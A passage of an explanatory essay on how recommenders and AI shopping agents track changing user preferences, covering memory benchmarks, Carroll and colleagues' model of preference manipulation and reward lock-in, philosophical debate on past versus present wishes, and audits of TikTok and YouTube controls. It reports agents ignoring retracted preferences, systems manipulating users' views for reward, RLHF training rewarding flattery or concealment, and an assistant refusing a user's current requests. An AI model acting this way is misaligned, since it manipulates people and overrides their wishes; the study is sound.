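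The test may also be a poor measure of keeping up with changes in a user's preferences. HabitusMem read only about the first 7,000 tokens of histories that ran to some 32,000. When Lu and colleagues gave most of that space to the latest messages instead, accuracy dropped by three points with one of the agents. If reading the oldest messages works better than reading the newest, the test can't depend much on recent changes. The *TRANSMEM* paper reports another weakness in the original PersonaMem. With the shorter histories, the wording of about a fifth of the questions gave away the answer, so the researchers removed those questions.

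Lu and colleagues also wrote their own small test, which is more informative about stale preferences. For each of ten topics, they kept the question the same and changed one thing in the history. The table shows how many of the ten questions each agent got right.

| The earlier preference | Qwen agent | DeepSeek agent |
|---|---|---|
| Still held | 10 | 10 |
| Replaced by a newer one | 9 | 9 |
| Withdrawn at the person's request | 1 | 2 |

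The agents followed a change of taste in nine of ten cases, but obeyed a request to stop using a preference in only one of ten. The memory had marked the withdrawn preference as retracted every time, and the agents read that label but usually used the preference anyway. Ten invented topics are too few to give a reliable rate, but a difference this large is hard to explain by chance.

This may be because a new preference gives the agent something to recommend, while a retraction only rules something out. A note telling the agent not to mention jasmine tea also adds the words "jasmine tea" to its input, which could prompt it to mention the tea. The experiment did not test either explanation.

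Someone who asks an assistant to forget something may want it to stop bringing the subject up, or may want the information deleted. Marking a stored preference "retracted" can meet the first request but not the second, because the record still names the preference.

### When the assistant buys or books

A person can scroll past an out-of-date suggestion in a feed, but an *agent*, an assistant that can take actions such as placing orders, may make a purchase based on the same mistake.

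*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that order deliveries, arrange visits to shops and restaurants, and book travel. It has 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. Some preferences appear, disappear or change between tasks. The agent has to infer users' preferences from conversations and from records of browsing, orders and reviews, many of which are irrelevant or misleading.

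Chen and colleagues compared three arrangements in which the agent could read the full history, keep its own notes, or retrieve relevant passages from storage. Among models running without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best with the full history.

| What the agent could use | Average score (out of 1) | Succeeded at least once in four attempts | Succeeded in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.456 | 65.2% | 26.7% |
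| Its own notes | 0.427 | 65.8% | 20.7% |
| Retrieved passages | 0.424 | 61.8% | 24.7% |

When the agent used its own notes instead of the full history, it was about as likely to get a task right at least once over repeated attempts, but less likely to get it right every time. A shopper could therefore make the same request on two days and get the right order on the first and the wrong one on the second, although nothing about the shopper had changed.

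Most of the failures on VitaBench 2.0 were probably not due to memory. Lu and colleagues ran two agents on the same tasks with a correct list of each user's preferences. They averaged 0.33 and 0.38, compared with 0.09 and 0.08 with no information about the user. Knowing what people want therefore helps a great deal, but agents that know it still make many mistakes. A low score on the benchmark doesn't show how often an agent acts on an outdated preference.

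Lu and colleagues describe a task in which an agent uses remembered preferences to make a purchase. A woman writes that she has forgotten to buy dog food and asks the agent to have some delivered. She doesn't give a brand, flavour, size or address, so the agent takes all four from memory. Its instructions are to prefer a past choice to a generic substitute, to decide for the user if she leaves the choice open, and to complete the purchase. The usual chicken flavour is out of stock, and she tells the agent to decide, so it buys beef, which the memory lists as the flavour she planned to try next. The agent got this right in all four attempts.

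Most people would be glad of this service. But the woman had also said that the food was expensive and that she would buy it only until Bao stopped liking it. The memory lists the scope of the brand record as "always", so if Bao stops liking the food, that record will not prompt the agent to check before ordering again.

A change of address can cause the same trouble. In one part of PersonaMem-v3, users had moved to a new city without telling the assistant, which had to recommend something local. Their history contained evidence of the move, yet seven of the eight systems scored between 47% and 53%, and the other scored 70%. Another part tested whether the assistant would warn users who were about to make a mistake, such as looking up trains to Newark when their flight left from JFK, and no system scored above 13%.

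Buying through an agent also removes evidence that would help correct the profile. Even a narrow feed usually shows several items, and the person can ignore the ones they don't want. When an agent picks one bag of dog food, the shopper never sees the other brands and can't show interest in them. Unless she complains, returns the bag or asks for something else, the system records only that the order went through.

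If the system then treats the order as her choice, it counts the agent's purchase as evidence for the preference that prompted it. Suppose she has bought a brand six times herself, and the agent then buys it once a month for a year. Her history now contains 18 purchases of that brand. The evidence looks three times as strong, but the agent made 12 of those purchases. This corresponds to the case in the earlier feedback loop model where *e* is 0 and the profile never corrects itself. If the log recorded who made each choice, the system could at least discount the agent's own purchases.

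It would also help if the agent asked before buying. According to Jiang and colleagues, Gemini Spark seeks confirmation before major actions. A confirmation lets the shopper stop a plainly wrong order, such as one going to her old address. If it names only the product the agent has chosen, it helps less with an outdated preference, because she has nothing to compare the product with.

Simulated users are little help in studying this loop. VitaBench 2.0 sets in advance when each user's preferences will change, so nothing the agent buys can alter them. An agent could order the same dog food a hundred times without making a simulated owner grow attached to it or stop considering other brands. The test can therefore detect stale and misread preferences, but not preferences the agent has induced.

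Agents might also make different people's choices more alike. When Jiang and colleagues used a language model to fill in details missing from their users' profiles, they found that it could repeatedly choose the same common defaults, and they had to add a procedure to keep the users varied. An agent must fill a similar gap when it shops for someone whose preferences it has no record of. If it chose the same popular brand for a thousand new customers, and each order was saved in the customer's history as a past choice, all of those histories would contain the same preference even though no customer had expressed it.

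## Whose wishes should count when a person changes?

Suppose an agent has bought a woman the same dog food every month for a year, and she tells it to stop. Most people would expect it to stop at once, however many orders are in her history. The argument behind that expectation has three premises:

1. A system that serves a person should act on that person's wishes.
2. When a person's wishes conflict over time, the present ones have authority.
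3. Past behaviour is only evidence of what the person wishes now.

The conclusion is that a clear present instruction should override the record.

An instruction is also only evidence of what a person wishes. People misspeak, and someone else may be using the account. The wording of a question can affect the answer too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems shape what people want, cites experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the odds were identical. An app that asks "Keep your jazz?" might likewise get a different answer from one that asks "Clear out old jazz?" But to take priority, the instruction only has to be better evidence than the record, and what a person says now about their current wishes will nearly always be better evidence than last year's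 clicks.

### Commitments in the record

Behaviour alone should not decide how a system treats someone later. The woman who read about her friend's illness for two weeks was not asking to see more about it for the rest of the year. But a user's record can also contain instructions, and some of them are about the future.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

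Alice made her first request because she expected to want fast food that evening and did not want to get it. The request was a commitment, not evidence of what she would want, so the premise that the past is only evidence covers clicks and purchases but not requests like hers. Whether the assistant should order the food depends on whether present wishes should override earlier ones.

### Do past wishes still give a reason to act?

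The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that, as Luper puts it in *Past Desires and the Dead*, we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Carroll and colleagues adapt one of Parfit's examples, in which a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet. If he lost all interest in poetry at forty, his ambition at twenty would give him no reason to write poems.

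Ambitions are a hard case for this thesis because they don't depend on the person still having them later. Someone who wants to swim at noon usually wants to only if they still feel like it then. But the young Derek wanted to be a poet whether or not he would still want it later, and Alice wanted her assistant to refuse her even if she later asked for fries. If even wishes like these stop counting once the person no longer has them, the assistant should order the fries.

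Luper doubts Parfit's case for the thesis, but finds that the thesis does not commit Parfit to the view that it doesn't matter how events after our deaths affect our desires. This is important because most people think a will should count even though its author no longer wants anything.

A stronger argument for refusing Alice appeals to her future rather than her past. According to the Self-interest Theory, as Parfit (1984) describes it in *Rationality and Time*, people should give equal weight to all parts of their future. Alice's health in ten years then counts as much as her pleasure tonight, even if she never asked for a diet. Parfit rejected this theory. In Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, he objects that it treats differences between people as supremely important but differences between times in one life as unimportant, which leaves it open to attack from both morality and theories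 based on present aims. Even if the theory were true, it would not give a company the right to refuse Alice, because it is about what she should choose for herself.

A person's ties to an earlier self can weaken gradually, but both views treat the matter as all or nothing. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, holds that personal identity consists of psychological and physical continuities that come in degrees, and that weaker connections make past commitments less binding. On this view, Alice's request has more force after a week than after twenty years.

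In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes that people whose values change should decide by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Suppose Alice made her request in January, and refusing the food is worth 10 to her January self and −6 to her present self. For simplicity, this example leaves out her future selves. If her January self gets 30% of the weight, the average is −1.2 and the assistant should order the food. If her January self gets 40%, the average is 0.4 and the assistant should refuse. The answer depends on the weights, which no log of her behaviour contains. The calculation also assumes that both selves' numbers are on the same scale, which Carroll and colleagues describe as contested.

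An assistant could avoid much of this difficulty by asking Alice, when she makes the commitment, how she should be able to cancel it. She might say that it should refuse single orders but drop the whole arrangement if she asks twice, a day apart. She would then have to wait a day at most, and her earlier wish would still have some protection. If she set no terms, the assistant should probably follow her present wish. If ordering the food turns out to be a mistake, she has one bad meal, whereas an assistant that she can't release from an old instruction is no longer under her control.

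### Bob and the conspiracy content

The present wish has a weaker claim if the system produced it. Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story with an assistant whose training rewards it for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health raises that satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a result that might have horrified her at the start.

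Their paper gives a mathematical model of such cases. It extends the *Markov decision process*, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. The ordinary version has four parts:

- *S*, the states the world can be in.
- *A*, the actions the system can take.
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the reward for that step.

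The system looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward over a *horizon* of *H* steps. Keeping *R* fixed amounts to assuming that the person's preferences never change.

Carroll and colleagues add Θ, the set of states of mind a person can be in, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ. The transition rule becomes *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each reward function can score any action, even one the system takes while the person is in a different state of mind. This lets the model represent people's opinions about how others should treat them after they change.

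In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's two reward functions score these actions as follows.

| Bob's state of mind | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best by both sets of scores, so someone has to choose which Bob to listen to. One plausible choice is *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the reward function that Bob has at that step:

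total = *R*_θ₀(step 0) + *R*_θ₁(step 1) + … + *R*_θ₍H−1₎(step *H* − 1)

If Bob starts in his natural state and the system always leaves him alone, the total is 10*H*. If it always shows him conspiracy content, the first step subtracts 100 and each later step adds 100, for a total of 100*H* − 200.

| Horizon | Always leave him alone | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
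| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Recommenders that learn by trial and error to maximise engagement over a series of recommendations come close to this objective, because each click comes from the person's state of mind at the time. The paper also proves a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions and a permanent change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, the system earns more in total by causing the change, provided the horizon is long enough. This is because any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain grows with every step.

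Another of the paper's examples makes it hard for a defender of real-time reward to argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist. In her ordinary state of mind, a user scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In her influenced state, she scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. She prefers being left alone in both states, by the same margin. Real-time reward still favours influencing her at every step except the last, because she gives everything higher scores once the system has changed her. Maximising a person's satisfaction over time can therefore mean acting against a preference she holds throughout.

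### How a system can lock in the first preference

The obvious alternative is *initial reward*, which scores every step by the reward function that the person had at the start:

total = *R*_θ₀(step 0) + *R*_θ₀(step 1) + … + *R*_θ₀(step *H* − 1)

This seems safer, because the system can't raise its score by giving Bob new preferences. It works if Bob starts in his natural state, since leaving him alone for ten steps scores 100 and showing him conspiracy content scores −1,000.

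But suppose the company first learns Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist. Ten steps of conspiracy content now score 1,000, and leaving him alone scores −1,000. If Bob later loses interest by chance, his own reward function scores more of this content at −100. The system still uses his old reward function, which scores it at 100, so it shows him the content and converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. It is a stronger effect than a profile updating slowly, because reversing the person's change of mind raises the system's score.

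Regularly retraining the system on Bob's latest preferences is unlikely to solve the problem, because he will probably be a conspiracy theorist again when the company asks him. Suppose he has a 5% chance each day of losing interest on his own, and the system's recommendations always revive his interest the next day. He is then a conspiracy theorist on 20 days out of 21. A company that relearned his preferences on one day each month would take 21 months, on average, to catch him on a day when he wanted something else.

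Lock-in can also prevent a person from changing. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a user called Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

These examples and their numbers are invented. One example can prove that an objective can fail, but it doesn't show that a working recommender has ever treated anyone the way this system treats Bob.

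### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table shows how each treats Bob, who starts in his natural state, and Derek, who longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. An assistant could either motivate Derek to take up poetry or leave him alone.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Favours turning people into easier ones to satisfy |
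| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Ignores what the person wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Lock-in, and possibly lasting unhappiness |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Can't aim for improvement beyond that natural course |
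| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how they change | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Less capable, and can still influence people |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone has to pick |
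| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, stands for "Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable". A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction:

expected total under *R*_θ with the policy ≥ expected total under *R*_θ with inaction, for every θ

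Among the policies that pass, the system must use one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making things worse for another. This sometimes lets the system help. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either one.

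Only ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward treat both Bob and Derek acceptably, and they do so by taking no action. Inaction is less attractive for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she scores them at 100 and −100. All four scores match Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only these scores can produce both outcomes.

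Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives risks either influencing people in undesirable ways or being too cautious, and that the problem may have no straightforward solution. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved it.

Inaction is also hard to define for a feed, because a feed always has to show something. In an example about clickbait, the paper treats ordinary news as inaction because a ranking by upvotes would probably show it, but acknowledges that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A feed of popular items also influences people, so a company could make its recommender look harmless by comparing it with a bad default.

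### Serving a wish that the system produced

The argument for the present wish is closest to myopic reward, since both concern only what the person wants now. A myopic system never turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist while he objects, but if he becomes one for some other reason, it gives him conspiracy content.

That may be the right way to treat Bob's request, but it doesn't settle whether the system treated him well. If Bob asks for conspiracy videos and the company refuses because his interest isn't really his own, it is claiming to know which of his beliefs are really his. It may have other reasons to refuse, such as a rule against harmful content. But if the company's own recommendations converted him, his later approval is no evidence that it was right to convert him. So a person's instruction can have authority over what they see today without justifying the recommendations that led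 them to give it.

A company would find it difficult to separate these two uses of a person's approval during training. The usual method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken it to final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them, so training can reward flattering them or hiding information from them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, acknowledges that human preferences constantly drift and that modelling them at best compresses many dimensions into one number.

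It is also hard to tell whether a recommender is myopic. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by how much it would add to watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that regularly retraining such a system on its own results can, under favourable conditions, lead to the same policy as planning ahead. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses users' trust later, and only a longer horizon takes that loss into account, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also reward a system for forming habits that a short-sighted system would never discover.

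Kanwal and Tran accept much of this analysis but consider ParetoUD too conservative, since it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want designers to limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. Their system would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several constraints. One of these is *reflective endorsement*:

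*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened between the system and the person, and θ_T is the person's state of mind at the end. *D* measures how dissatisfied the person in that final state is with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will allow.

This constraint would protect Derek, who would look back unhappily on his life as a poet. By itself, it would not protect Bob, because he looks back with approval once converted, which makes *D* low. Like final reward, the constraint relies on the person's view after the change, so it has the same weakness. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and keep people's beliefs well grounded, and Bob's protection would have to come mostly from those limits. They describe their formal model as a sketch and a starting point for later work.

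### Impulses

A momentary impulse raises a different problem, because the person may not have changed. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people give extra weight to immediate rewards, so they plan to wait for the later reward when both are far off, then switch to the earlier one as it approaches.

A common way to model this is to multiply everything in the future by a factor below 1. Suppose Alice's factor is 0.7, and that fast food gives her 6 units of pleasure when she eats it and costs her 8 units of health later. On the day before, both are in the future, so the meal is worth

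0.7 × 6 − 0.7 × 8 = −1.4

and she tells her assistant to refuse it. When she is hungry and could eat at once, the pleasure is no longer in the future, and the meal is worth

6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4

so she asks for it. Alice has learned nothing new, and the same formula describes her on both days. Her reversal tells the assistant how close dinner is and nothing about what she values.

The assistant therefore has less reason to abandon the diet if Alice asks for fast food only when she is hungry than if she also says at breakfast that she has finished with dieting. It could ask her at breakfast whether she still wants to diet. Placing a single order is a smaller step than abandoning the diet, and many people knowingly choose a pleasure they expect to regret slightly, so the assistant should place this order unless she has asked it to refuse such orders.

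The premise about present wishes also leaves unclear which present wish should count. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and lasting values. A person can have all four at once, and they can conflict. The man watching celebrity gossip at two in the morning wants the next video and also wants to be asleep. His clicks record the first wish, but if he tells the app to stop showing him gossip, he is probably expressing the second. For feeds, then, the problem of impulses mostly supports the argument for the present wish, because it is a stronger objection to inferring wishes from behaviour than to obeying instructions.

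### Can good service weaken a person's ability to choose?

Even if a system identifies the right wish, acting on it might not serve the person in the long run. *Algorithmic Challenges to Autonomous Choice* (Gal, 2018), a law article about algorithms that choose and buy things for people, describes a conflict between efficiently fulfilling people's short-term preferences and preserving their long-term ability to form preferences. A woman who has a software agent buy her dog's food saves time, but after a few years she may have little idea what she would choose herself.

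According to a summary, Gal's *Algorithms Challenge Human Autonomous Choice* gives three reasons to value choice. The first is efficiency, though algorithms often choose more efficiently than people. But if decision-making needs exercise like a muscle, delegating some choices could make people worse at others. The second is psychological. People shape their identities and take responsibility through their choices, although choosing can also burden them with doubt and too much information. The third is political, since liberal thought values people's control over their own lives regardless of how well they choose.

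Gal acknowledges the obvious reply that handing a choice to an algorithm is itself a choice, and asks whether people might still direct their own lives if they make the major choices and delegate the rest. That seems reasonable for one of her examples, a washing machine that orders its own detergent. It is less reasonable for choosing a partner or voting, where making the choice may matter more than getting the best result. Many tastes fall somewhere in between. Few people would mind losing the ability to choose detergent, but more might mind no longer knowing what music they like.

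She offers her comparison with a muscle as a hypothesis. If it is correct, it creates a problem for the argument for following the present wish, because someone who rarely chooses may have no clear present wish to state. The system would then have to rely on the record instead.

*How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, a May 2026 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), makes the opposing case. ITIF is a Washington think tank whose funders have included large technology companies such as Google, which have an interest in the outcome. The report argues that personalisation helps people find what they want among more products, songs and articles than they could search through, and that recommenders introduce them to niche products and small creators they might never have found.

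ITIF supports this with figures on use. By 2020, people had listened to more than 2.3 billion hours of Spotify's personalised Discover Weekly playlists, and in 2016 Netflix attributed more than 80% of viewing to recommendations. These figures show that people rely on recommendations, but they don't show whether people find a wider range of things as a result, since a service that narrowed everyone's taste could report the same numbers. ITIF's history of personalisation is more persuasive. In the 1990s, users arranged their own home pages and settings, but this became hard to keep up as the amount of material grew. A system that acted only on explicit instructions would bring much of that work back.

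ITIF and Gal could both be right, because a listener can discover more artists than her parents did and still be worse than they were at finding music without help. An experiment could test this by randomly withdrawing recommendations from some long-term users for a few months, then comparing how widely the two groups explore and how satisfied they are with their choices.

The result might also depend on how the system learns about its users. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, an article on language models that adapt to individuals, list greater autonomy among the possible benefits and narrower information among the risks. They contrast systems that involve the user in a conscious, reflective process with systems that draw inferences from a passive one. They do not claim that users would endorse the results on reflection,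 particularly for the passive kind. An assistant that sometimes asks its user to choose between two unfamiliar albums gives her practice in choosing and gets fresh evidence of her taste, though it takes a little of her time.

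## Do user controls change what is recommended?

Few feeds ask users to choose between two items, such as albums. Platforms instead provide controls that users have to find for themselves. The woman who read about her friend's illness could mark a headline "not interested", filter out the name of the disease, delete those two weeks from her history or reset her feed. Each of these affects her profile differently, and outside researchers have tested only a few of them.

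### What each control does to the profile

The controls that platforms offered in late 2026 fall into seven kinds.

| Control | Effect on the profile | Example | How an unwanted topic can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further signal | Adds negative evidence to everything already there | "Not interested" on TikTok, YouTube and Facebook | Later behaviour outweighs the signal |
| Filter on output | None, because it removes items after the system has chosen them | TikTok's keyword filters | Through items the filter doesn't match |
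| Edit of listed interests | Adds or removes an entry | Instagram's Your Algorithm, TikTok's topic controls | Through related interests still on the list |
| Deletion of history | Removes some of the evidence | Deleting videos from YouTube's watch history | The remaining evidence supports the same inference |
| Reset | Starts the profile again | TikTok's refresh, Instagram's reset | The person's habits rebuild the old profile |
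| Feed without profiling | None, but the feed stops using the profile | A feed of followed accounts in date order | The person switches back |
| Instruction in the user's own words | Adds a statement that a language model interprets | Facebook's new feedback tools, Dear Algo on Threads | The request expires, or the model misunderstands it |

Facebook's newest tools, from October 2026, combine several of these. *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (Meta, 2026) describes a page where users add and manage topics for Feed and Reels. When someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may also ask a follow-up question, which they can answer in their own words. Meta promises that recommendations will change within the same session. *Tired of AI slop?* (Kumari, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants more smartphone reviews but fewer promotional videos, which a single tap could not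 express. Facebook's update a year earlier offered only a clearer "Not Interested" option and a way to flag comments (Kumari, 2025, *Facebook shows 'friend bubbles' on reels, posts they have liked*).

Facebook combines a user's written instruction with the profile it already has, which Meta describes as "everything we already understand about what you enjoy". If the reader in the illness example asked to see less about the disease, Facebook would weigh her request against two weeks of clicks. Meta does not say in its announcement how much each would count.

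Controls also differ in how long they are meant to last. Requests on Threads are temporary. On Instagram, Guo and colleagues explain, the system stores a user's additions and removals separately from its own inferences and gives them priority until the user changes them. This stops the system from relearning an interest that someone has removed, but a permanent entry can become outdated. A man who adds "wedding venues" while planning his wedding has to remember to remove it afterwards, whereas an inferred interest might have expired on its own.

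Deleting a video from a user's history stops the recommender from looking it up, but the company may already have trained its ranking model on that view. A reset removes more of the evidence but doesn't change the person's habits. Someone who watches celebrity gossip at two in the morning will soon have a similar profile again. A reset is therefore better for clearing an outdated or wrongly inferred preference than for curbing an impulse.

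### Four questions for a test

A test of a control has to answer four separate questions:

1. *Does it act?* Feeds change all the time, so a tester needs a comparison account or group that differs only in not using the control.
2. *How strongly?* A change can be too large to put down to chance and still too small for the user to notice.
3. *For how long?* A topic that disappears for an evening may return the next week.
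4. *Does it match what the user meant?* If the illness reader taps "not interested" on a headline, she may be rejecting that article, that newspaper, that disease or all medical news.

The fourth question is the hardest, because the tap itself doesn't contain the answer.

Testers also have to decide what to count. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, analysed six months of logs from a mobile news app, covering 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. Stated preferences, recommendations and clicks each gave different information, and none could replace the others. A tester who counted only clicks might conclude that a control had worked when the user had stopped clicking on a topic but the feed still showed just as much of it. The TikTok and YouTube studies avoid this mistake by counting what the platform recommended.

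### TikTok's "Not Interested" button

The fullest independent test of a TikTok control is the 2026 audit by Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University. They used automated accounts that imitated users (a sock-puppet audit) and ran them on emulated Android phones because most people use TikTok's mobile app. They ran the whole experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting.

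In the first phase, an account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on the main feed, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest within two seconds. The account's topic made up 44.5% of the 200 videos in the cooking account, 44.5% in the betting account and 38% in the fitness account. In accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the videos, and betting and fitness 1.5% each.

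The researchers then copied the trained account by recording the data it had sent to TikTok about the videos in its feed and replaying that data from new accounts. In a check with cooking videos, the feeds of four copies were statistically indistinguishable from the original's. The researchers could therefore start the copies with the same history and vary only what they did next.

In the second phase, each run had four copies of the trained account. Two skipped every video, and the other two watched the videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested". Two accounts with no history of watching the topic served as a baseline. Each account went through another 200 videos.

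The size of the effect is clearest in a preliminary test on cooking, because it also included copies that kept watching. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for those copies, 16% for copies that skipped and 4.75% for copies that used the button, a share not significantly different from the baseline. In the main experiment, skipping and the button both reduced the topic over time. The button did significantly better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs (three each for cooking and fitness, four for betting), with no clear difference in the other five.

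These results may understate the button's effect. The accounts watched each video before marking it, and watching is a sign of interest. A person tired of cooking videos would probably press the button right away if they knew where to find it. TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

In the third phase, one account in each pair carried on as before, while the other began watching videos on the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if, across 200 videos, the second account received significantly more on the topic than the first.

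| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, the university's own report on the audit, warns that rejected topics may reappear "within minutes" after a user stops pressing the button. This describes the experiment loosely, because the audit measured returns in videos, not minutes, and an automated account that skips most videos within two seconds gets through many of them in a few minutes. More importantly, the accounts also went back to watching the topic when they stopped pressing the button. No account stopped pressing and then skipped the videos, so the audit can't show how soon a topic such as cooking returns for someone who still doesn't want it.

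When an account starts watching cooking videos again, showing it more of them may be the right response. The first phase showed that TikTok can learn an interest within 200 videos, so the return of cooking recommendations does not prove that the old profile survived. To test whether it did, the researchers would need to compare the account with a new one that started watching cooking videos at the same time. If cooking recommendations increased faster in the older account, its earlier interest would still be affecting what TikTok showed it.

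The ten runs without a relapse after "Not Interested" suggest that the button can keep having an effect after the person stops using it, even when their new behaviour points the other way. But the test for a relapse was strict, so smaller returns of the topic would not appear in the table. If the account still pressing the button saw 10 videos on the topic out of 200, the other account would have had to see about 25 before the difference counted.

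Unlike most people, the accounts also had only one interest. A real user who skipped cooking videos would find other things to watch, which might push cooking out faster. The audit did not test TikTok's keyword filters or its refresh feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, classified videos as on or off topic using their descriptions and hashtags. In a check against human raters, it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true shares for cooking were probably somewhat higher.

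TikTok had not replied to the university's request for comment when Northeastern Global News published its report.

### Two verdicts on YouTube's buttons

Two earlier studies tested YouTube's controls and came to very different conclusions about "Not interested".

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran a field experiment with volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes the method. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos and randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In a control group it sent nothing. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that 22,722 people took part.

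Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each with one that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube recommended later. They counted the later video as a bad recommendation if the two were too similar. Tubefilter (2022) reports bad recommendation rates of 39% in the control group, 35% after a dislike or a "not interested", and 28% after removal from history. These are shares of the pairs checked, although Tubefilter describes them as shares of participants.

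Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts instead. In August 2022, 139 accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the political right. This raised the topic's share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. Each account then repeated a single strategy 40 times, such as pressing "Not interested" on a homepage video about the topic when one appeared. The team also surveyed American adults about the buttons and weighted the answers to represent the country's adult YouTube users.

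| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Users who knew of it | Those who had used it* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% | 83% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% | 81% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% | 54% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for recommended ones | 94% | 38% |

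*To remove unwanted recommendations, among people who had received some and knew of the control.

"Not interested" was the weakest control in Mozilla's study and the strongest in the study that used automated accounts, probably because the two studies used it differently. The automated accounts pressed it repeatedly on one topic, watched nothing more on that topic, and checked the homepage straight afterwards. Mozilla's volunteers rejected any videos they disliked, carried on using YouTube, and may have watched similar videos later. The button's effect may well be weak after one press but grow strong after a few dozen. Kaplan and colleagues also pressed it persistently and found a large effect.

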